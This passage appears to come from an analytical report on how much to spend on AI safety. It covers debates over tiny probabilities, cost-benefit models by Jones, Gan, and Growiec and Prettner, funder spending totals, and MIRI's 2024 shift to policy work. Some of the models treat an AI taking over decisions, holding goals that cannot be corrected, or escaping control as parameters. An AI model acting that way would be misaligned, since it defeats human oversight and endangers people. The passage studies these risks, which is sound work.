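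Some of these objections have held up better than others. Karnofsky was too confident that tools would remain the normal form of AI. Companies now build AI systems that act as agents, because customers want software that finishes a job as well as software that gives advice. He was closer to the truth about the relevance of the institute's early theory, which assumed that designers would write out a precise goal for an AI system. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of data instead. MIRI moved away from technical research in 2024.

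Tallinn's comparison also leaves out the donor's alternatives. A dying patient may have little to lose from a bad treatment, but a donor could have supported a better group or kept the money until one existed. Karnofsky advised anyone who cared about existential risk but agreed with him about the institute to keep the money. He did not think an organisation deserved a donation just because it was the only one working on a problem.

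Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself. He said it had published little, had few impressive endorsements and set itself hardly any goals by which outsiders could judge it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that each complaint was either correct or had not yet been clearly answered by the institute. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour, but still thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving it.

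### Paying for probable failures

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. In a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Like an investor in start-ups, it expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. These are successes, like LIGO, and don't show how often such projects succeed.

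A 5% or 10% chance is very different from a mugger's, so the essay need not be a reversal of his position in 2011. If a funder makes a hundred unrelated grants and correctly estimates that each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1%. If they do all fail, the funder has good reason to think it has been too optimistic. If each grant had a one-in-a-million chance, a hundred failures would reveal almost nothing, and the funder could go on making such grants for centuries without finding out whether its judgement was any good.

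Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that same year, although it reported strong reservations about the institute's research after its technical advisers and outside academics had reviewed it. It compared the work under review with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to AI risk and brought people into the field, and partly because the reviewers might be wrong about an unusual approach. It gave less than MIRI could have used, to show that its support was limited.

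This decision was more defensible than a donation based on "even a chance", because the funder had checked the research, found benefits that did not depend on it, and committed only a modest amount. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, after an outside machine learning researcher wrote a very favourable review of one of MIRI's papers. One good review is weak evidence for a grant of that size, but the funder was at least responding to the quality of the research.

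### Should anyone ignore tiny probabilities?

Many people instinctively treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this as rational in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day, which such men do not usually worry about. Monton suggests a far lower cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would still let Pascal keep his wallet in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, where a mugger promises him a vast but extremely unlikely reward for handing it over.

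No cutoff has an obvious justification. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay that tries to derive one, concedes that its answer is somewhat arbitrary. It is also unclear which probabilities to compare with the cutoff. A disaster with a 1% chance might happen in any of a quintillion slightly different ways, each with a probability far below Monton's limit. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole 1%. The cutoff therefore needs a rule for grouping outcomes, and different rules can lead to different decisions.

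Hayden Wilkinson argues against cutoffs in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism here is the view that any nonzero chance of a prize is better than a guaranteed benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson agrees that this is hard to accept but thinks the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects fanaticism by claiming that there is a limit to how good the world can be may find that the right choice today depends on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because their happiness counts toward the limit.

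Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous payoffs has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the prize by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so he will almost certainly die that night.

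The man can avoid this result in two ways. He can refuse one of the trades. With Monton's cutoff, for instance, he would stop after about 35,000 of them, turning down a tenfold increase in the prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, even though he had accepted the same terms thousands of times before. Or he can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first, in which case he no longer has a consistent ranking of his options. Otherwise, he has to accept the last ticket.

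Beckstead and Thomas do not claim to know which of these is least bad. They show that every general rule for handling long shots leads to strange conclusions, which weakens any argument that dismisses a long shot just because defending it does so too. Their result does not support any particular estimates. Even a committed fanatic can think that a charity has no effect on the risk of extinction, or increases it.

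### Astronomical payoffs

Tiny probabilities matter in this debate only because the payoff might be enormous. In a 2015 criticism of AI risk charities, the journalist Dylan Matthews discussed an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ people. Reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷ would then save 10³⁷ people in expectation, but a reduction of 10⁻⁶⁰ would save only a millionth of a person. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell such small probabilities apart.

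Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that the AI risk movement does not depend on this argument or use it often. Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2012 that the institute's most prominent people rejected the argument, although he kept hearing it from their supporters.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the payoff itself. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he examines a simple model in which every century humanity survives is worth *v* and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. If people survive this century, the expected value of all the centuries, including this one, is *v*/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by an amount *d* is therefore worth

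*d* × *v*/*r*.

If the risk is 20% every century, lowering it by one percentage point this century is worth 0.05*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only *v*, because every later century has the same 20% risk. People who believe that the danger is high and permanent should therefore expect a short future and put a lower value on protecting it.

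Reducing the risk has astronomical value if the danger is high now but will soon fall. If the risk in later centuries were only 0.001%, the same one-point reduction would be worth about 1,000*v*, or 20,000 times as much. Some defenders of AI safety research expect the risk to fall this way, because a well-designed AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak. He also criticises estimates that assume humanity will grow to fill the available space, since populations in many rich countries are expected to shrink.

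His criticism seriously weakens an argument that multiplies 10⁵⁴ people by a tiny probability. It matters much less to someone who thinks that AI could plausibly kill the eight billion people now alive and that research could noticeably reduce the danger.

### Whose chance is tiny?

Many researchers think the danger is plausible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. People who study AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median of only 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Even that is about 1 in 260, far higher than the risk of death people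 accept when they fly.

The chance that one person's contribution prevents the catastrophe is far smaller. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that doubling the number of safety researchers from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce it to 9%. On average, each newcomer's career would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who pays for one month of a 20-year career would have a 1 in 24 million chance. These figures are invented, but one person's chance of changing the outcome will be similarly small in any large shared effort.

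Voters also act on a tiny chance of a large benefit. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated in *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (2012) that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, rising to about 1 in 10 million in a few closely contested states. If the better candidate would make 300 million people better off by $1,000 each, an average vote has an expected value to the country of $5,000. Economists disagree about whether voting is worthwhile, but few people compare it to Pascal's mugging.

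In both cases, a high cutoff works badly for shared efforts. Under Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, each of the thousand new researchers should ignore their 1 in 100,000 chance of helping and stay away, and together they would give up a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Monton's cutoff is low enough to avoid this problem. If each career costs $4 million, a single dollar buys a 1 in 400 billion chance, which is still about 5,000 times his limit.

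Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. He wrote that any large project that either succeeds or fails has a tiny chance of success per dollar, which resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole project's chance is also tiny. He would not himself join a long-term project with an overall chance of only 1 in 2,000. With a world population of about seven billion, Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar implies a chance of about 1 in 900 million per dollar, and about 1 in 1,600 for a year of the institute's budget. Neither is alarming if the whole effort really had a 7% chance.

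But even when the overall chance is good, an extra dollar may not increase it proportionately. Most of the 7% might come from work that other people would fund anyway, or from one discovery that more money would not bring any closer. A government or foundation that pays for much of a field can estimate what its contribution adds more easily than someone giving $100, because it can ask what would happen if the work stopped.

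The comparison with voting is weakest because voters usually know which candidate their ballot will help, while a donor to AI safety may not know whether a project will reduce the danger. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful and speed up its development. Suppose a donation has a 12 in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 10 in a billion chance of causing one. Its net effect is 2 in a billion, a sixth of what its supporters would claim if they counted only the benefit. If the chance of harm is really 13 in a billion, the donation makes things worse, and a larger estimate of what is at stake makes it look even worse.

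## Calculations of how much to spend on AI safety

Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out a budget for AI safety without relying on tiny probabilities or the value of a vast future. Most start from a test that governments use to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost.

### The price of a small risk

The test depends on the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Officials estimate it from how much people would pay to avoid small risks, using surveys or the extra wages employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2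 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

An agency multiplies this value by the number of deaths it expects a measure to prevent, discounts future benefits, and compares the result with the cost. The agency does not have to count people who haven't been born yet.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They think arguments based on future generations go too far, because these would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay only about as much as their own safety is worth to them.

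They use Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. An average American would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

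They then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion.

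The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the figure means but provides no evidence for it. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would make the package look much better still.

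AI safety and governance research accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. Past experience provides a separate justification for the pandemic measures. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts Covid's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. On the cautious assumptions above, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a small reduction, but the case for the whole package doesn't establish that AI research would achieve it.

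The result also depends on how the government values life. Some health economists value each healthy year instead of each life. At $100,000 a year, the same 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a figure that American analysts often quote, it is worth about half the cost.

Governments can also change how they weigh costs and benefits. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the White House budget office updated its cost-benefit instructions in 2023, then withdrew the update in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its clean air rules save by reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the agency called its earlier valuations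 too uncertain. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) adds that the change applies "for now". An agency that leaves out uncertain benefits in effect values them at zero. Estimates of AI risk are far less certain than estimates of the harm from fine particles, so almost no AI safety programme could pass a cost-benefit test that left out uncertain benefits.

### Jones and the 1% of GDP

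Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of the people at risk, by his figures, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in reduced economic activity to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. It is also unclear how much spending on AI safety would reduce the risk, whereas people knew that staying at home would slow the virus.

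He then calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment out at 5% to 10% of income a year. This calculation applies the value of a statistical life to a much larger risk than those economists usually measure it from, which are around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger.

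The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending might remove only part of it or none. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone or never does. The person chooses spending to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*)*βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming *c* now, *δ* is the risk of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. Spending should rise until the last dollar removes just enough risk to make up for the lost consumption.

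Two numbers describe how well the spending works. One is *φ*, the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. The other is *ξ*, the share of that removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it. If the country spends a share *s* of GDP every year, a starting risk of *δ*₀ falls to

*δ* = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^(*Ts*)].

In his baseline the starting risk is 1%, the period is ten years, and *φ* and *ξ* are both 0.5. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

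| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| The starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |

Recommended spending is below the baseline if research is very effective, because the work is finished sooner, and also if it is ineffective, because each dollar achieves so little. When effectiveness (*ξ*) is low, recommended spending falls steeply, from 7.2% of GDP when *ξ* is 0.2 to nothing when it is below about 0.15.

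Jones doesn't include a separate chance that the research fails, but his formula can represent one. A 40% chance that half the risk is removable, with a 60% chance that none of it is, has the same expected effect as certainty that 20% is removable. The best spending is then 5.9% of GDP. If the chance that research can help at all is below about 24%, the best spending in the model is zero, so low odds can justify refusing funding even when human extinction is at stake.

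To allow for his uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, such as a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65.1% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. This is the basis for the claim in his abstract that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios without counting future generations. However, Jones worked out the best amount in each simulation as if the effectiveness of the spending were already known, while a real government has to choose an amount before it knows this.

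A bigger problem, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper, is that baseline spending is about four times what the extra safety is worth. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. This reduces risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life as a multiple of one year's consumption, so it undercounts the cost about tenfold. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Some spending would be justified in fewer than one in five simulations.

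*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Gordon and Loeb's 2002 work on computer security showed that, under broad assumptions about diminishing returns, an organisation should never spend more on protection than about 37% of the loss it would expect without it. The same limit holds for the curve Jones uses. In his baseline, the removable risk is half of 1%, worth $50,000 per person, so spending more than about $18,000 per person in total, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years, would not be justified, however effective it was.

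Jones also gives a rougher calculation, which still supports spending on safety, but less than Jones concludes. It assumes that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and by 180, the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption, gives 1.8%. Jones reads this as a share of GDP to spend each year, but it is the total for the whole period, about $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that would be $34 billion a year for the United States. The result depends on the 0.01, which Jones calls plausible but did not measure.

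### Paying to make a rich future safe

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task, takes over the important decisions and makes the economy grow by perhaps 30% a year. They also split the risk of doom into steps. If *p*₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that its goals start out well but nobody can correct them later, the total is

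*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If each step has a 50% chance, the total is 19%.

One paper finds that society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of later extinction, it should be willing to give up at least 10%. The paper concludes that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

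The 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds, because people would be giving up most of a very rich future. No one could take that share from today's economy. People would live on an eighth of what they could otherwise consume, but at 30% growth the economy becomes eight times larger in about seven years, so they would get rich about seven years later.

Growiec and Prettner's calculation also assumes that the payment is certain to replace a risky future with a safe one. If it had only a 1% chance of doing so, the same method would give a willingness to pay of about 2% of consumption instead of 87.5%, which is still a great deal of money. But to conclude that the world should spend more on safety research in particular, someone has to show that the research has a reasonable chance of helping, and their model doesn't address this.

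Its results also depend heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. At the rate Growiec and Prettner think realistic, society should build such an AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The acceptable risk rises to 45% if extra wealth loses its value somewhat more slowly, and falls to about 1 in 87,000 if it does so somewhat faster. All three rates are within the range they consider reasonable. Economists estimate this rate from ordinary decisions about saving and risk, which may be a poor guide to how people would weigh enormous wealth against extinction.

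### Dividing a company's computing power

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how an AI company divides its computing power in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its computing power for research to make the AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

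The danger in any month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is the AI's capability. The *h* term is the danger of running a system at that level and the *k* term is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger from every later system. Safety research has diminishing returns. If *s* is its share of computing power, knowledge grows in proportion to

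½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

At full speed the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. If the company takes computing power from customers and keeps safety's share at 14.8%, the chance falls to 57.7%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and gradually cuts that to 5%, the chance falls to 51%. Either way, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Early research works better because it protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while there are fewer computers and the AI is weaker. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, concentrating safety research early lowers it to about 14%.

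These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also guessed that a system of outside safety checks would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treated those checks as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce that reduction, each month of safety research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan also assumed that safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI gets stronger, that the danger ends after the 18 months, and that the company obeys the regulator. The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the assumption that safety research is productive, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

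Gan's model is more useful for deciding what to give up for safety. Taking computing power from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays better AI. In the main case, taking it from customers does less harm if the company uses less than about 64% of its computing power for capability research. Above that, the company should slow the research instead, because this harms its customers less.

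The productivity of safety research matters even more if a government wants guarantees. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a government that promises to keep the danger below about 5% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

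The 17 months grow longer if research is less productive than Gan assumed. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, they exceed 30 months and no policy can keep both promises. Gan describes a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company needs only an eighth of it to keep to that schedule and can use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

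Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan inferred a number from other people's guesses, and an error of less than half in that number would determine whether the government's plan is possible.

### A break-even chance for one programme

A funder can also work out the break-even chance of success for a single programme. Take a country of 340 million people, a value of $10 million per life, and a 1% risk that AI kills everyone. Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of that risk if it worked. Success would then be worth

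340 million × $10 million × 1% × 1/10 = $3.4 trillion.

The break-even chance is therefore about 0.3%. A programme with a 5% chance would be worth $170 billion in expectation, 17 times its cost.

The answer moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change | Value of success | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 trillion | 0.29% |
| A life is worth $14.2 million | $4.8 trillion | 0.21% |
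| A life is worth $5 million | $1.7 trillion | 0.59% |
| The risk is 5% | $17 trillion | 0.06% |
| The risk is 0.1% | $340 billion | 2.9% |
| Success removes a hundredth of the risk | $340 billion | 2.9% |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $1.7 trillion | 0.58% |
| The programme costs $100 billion | $3.4 trillion | 2.9% |

Changing any one of the original figures would justify rejecting the programme only if it were also quite unlikely to work. But when several figures change, their effects multiply. If a life is worth $5 million, the risk is 0.1%, success removes a hundredth of that risk and the benefit comes in ten years, success is worth only $8.6 billion. The programme would then cost more than its benefits are worth even if it were certain to work.

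The most optimistic assumption may be that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. With Jones's baseline figures, $10 billion would remove about one part in 8,300, which is worth about $4 billion, less than the programme costs. Jones chose his figure for the effect of spending to describe spending on the scale of the whole economy, and the first few billion dollars in a small field could easily achieve much more per dollar than the trillions after them. Still, a funder who quotes the 0.3% should be able to say what the researchers would produce and why it would remove a tenth of the risk.

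### Why a good average can hide a bad budget

Even if the whole programme is worth more than it costs, the last part of its budget may not be. Suppose that $2 billion would give the programme a 1.9% chance of success and the full $10 billion would raise this to 2%. The whole programme would be worth $68 billion in expectation, nearly seven times its cost. But the last $8 billion would add only 0.1 percentage points, worth $3.4 billion, so the funder should stop at $2 billion.

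Returns can fall this quickly when a field's funding grows faster than it can train people. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who cost $400,000 a year each, and it can double in size every two years without lowering its standards. It can use $400 million in the first year, but it would need more than nine years to grow enough to use $10 billion a year well. If the government offers the $10 billion at once, much of it will go to weaker projects or to higher pay for the same people. Spending on computers can grow faster, but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running on them.

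Jones's model assumes that money becomes research immediately. Optimal spending in the model therefore rises from 10.2% of GDP a year when the danger is twenty years away to 16.9% when it is five years away. In practice, a short deadline may be a reason to spend quickly on the people and computers already available, but it also reduces how much money can help. A funder that expects to need a larger field later should start paying for training well before it knows exactly what the researchers will work on.

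A programme can also pass the government test without being the best use of the money. At the 0.3% break-even chance of success, the government pays $10 million for each expected life saved. If safer roads could save lives for $1 million each, the AI programme would need a 2.9% chance of success to match them. To match a health programme that saved lives for $100,000 each, it would need a 29% chance.

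Suppose a charity gives equal weight to foreign lives and can save a life abroad for $5,000. Counting foreign lives also makes the AI programme look better, because removing a tenth of a 1% risk to eight billion people would save eight million lives in expectation. The programme would still need a 25% chance of success to match the charity's option of saving lives abroad. These prices are invented, but with prices like these, someone could accept the $3.4 trillion payoff, put the chance of success at 5%, and still reasonably give the money to something else.

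### Safety research that makes things worse

All the calculations so far assume that a failed programme does no harm beyond wasting its budget. But safety research can also increase the danger by speeding up the development of more capable AI.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much danger the extra speed could add. If a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later danger, then bringing every new system forward by a month loses about that much protection. A project that removed 5% of the danger but sped up progress by a month would leave the danger from each system about 4% higher than without the project. The company would spend less time running each system, which would offset some of this increase.

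Safety research can also encourage companies to take more risks. Suppose a company refuses to release a system because it has a 3% chance of causing a disaster. Researchers then halve that chance, and the company decides that 1.5% is acceptable and releases the system. The public now faces a 1.5% risk instead of none. The release may still be worthwhile if the system brings large enough benefits, but a funder who counted only the halved danger would think the research had reduced the risk to the public when it had increased it.

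In the break-even example, suppose the programme has some chance of removing a tenth of the risk and some chance of adding a tenth. To cover its $10 billion cost, the chance of helping has to exceed the chance of harm by 0.3 percentage points. With a 5% chance of helping and a 4% chance of harm, the programme is worth $34 billion before its cost. If the chance of harm is 6% instead, it does $34 billion of expected damage on top of its cost. Few funders could tell those two programmes apart in advance, so it may be more practical to favour research that is hard to use for anything but safety, or to make a company's agreement to slow down a condition of the grant.

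Gan also tested how much it matters whether a regulator knows about such side effects. The regulator had to set how the company divided its computing power before learning which of 13 versions of safety research was true. Compared with an informed choice, not knowing raised the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the versions where safety work didn't also make AI more capable, but could raise it by 5.9 points where it did. This is because faster progress leaves customers better off, and an informed regulator would use that gain to demand more safety research. A company without such a regulator could keep the extra speed.

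## Continuing or dropping AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

Philanthropies roughly tripled their spending on AI safety while economists were estimating how much the world should spend on it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors fund projects in public, gives figures for each main funder that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. During the same few years, two of the field's best-known research groups decided to put less effort into work they had once thought promising.

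### What the spending figures count

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 expected, $ million | What the 2026 figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Commitments, some for several years of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate, since the foundation has not published its safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target from a job advert, mostly other donors' money |
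| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Money it plans to raise and direct |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its main grant round only |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its first grant round |
| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Mostly estimates |

The list counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports another funder on it, but Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

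Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own totals as $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026. These totals cover technical safety research, security, and training people for the field. The $409 million in the table is higher because Manifund added up two of the funder's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

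These are commitments, some spanning several years, so researchers will not spend $1 billion of Coefficient's money in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, more than in all of 2025. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Government and company spending is harder to total. Britain's main alignment fund holds £27 million, but some of that comes from companies and charities. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on making AI more understandable and controllable. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That averages $50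 million a year, but researchers can't use it to pay salaries.

AI companies employ many safety researchers but generally don't publish what they cost. Even detailed accounts might not make this clear. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That share covers research of every kind, and safety research is hard to separate from the rest because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

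### MIRI's change of strategy

In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over its technical research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

MIRI based this partly on its own record. By the end of 2020, it had concluded that the new research programme it started in 2017 had largely failed. It thought most other researchers were either working on side issues or making assumptions that avoided the hard part of the problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI could match people in all areas.

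The other half of the argument was that policy had started to look more promising. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the US Senate's majority leader opened a meeting by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the halt should last "a very long time". If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them at least to build the legal and technical means to stop AI development later.

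MIRI thought this would very probably fail too, but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". It therefore made the low-odds argument in full by comparing the research with the best alternative, since poor odds alone would have counted against both options.

Campaigning for a halt and doing alignment research are closer in value than they look, because each makes the other more useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers have a 1% chance of solving alignment without a halt and a 30% chance with one, and that governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to one. The overall chance of success is about 2.5%. Campaigning that raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 6% adds 0.29 percentage points. Research that raises both chances of success by a tenth, to 1.1% and 33%, adds about 0.25. With figures like these, the better choice depends on which of the two improvements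 MIRI could more easily bring about. The campaign also achieves little unless somebody uses the extra time well. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought people should use it to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the long run, and that governments and AI companies needed technical evidence and workable safety standards more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that regulation would make much progress in the next one to three years. She accepted that research might not solve alignment but argued that it had other uses, including making the policy work more convincing.

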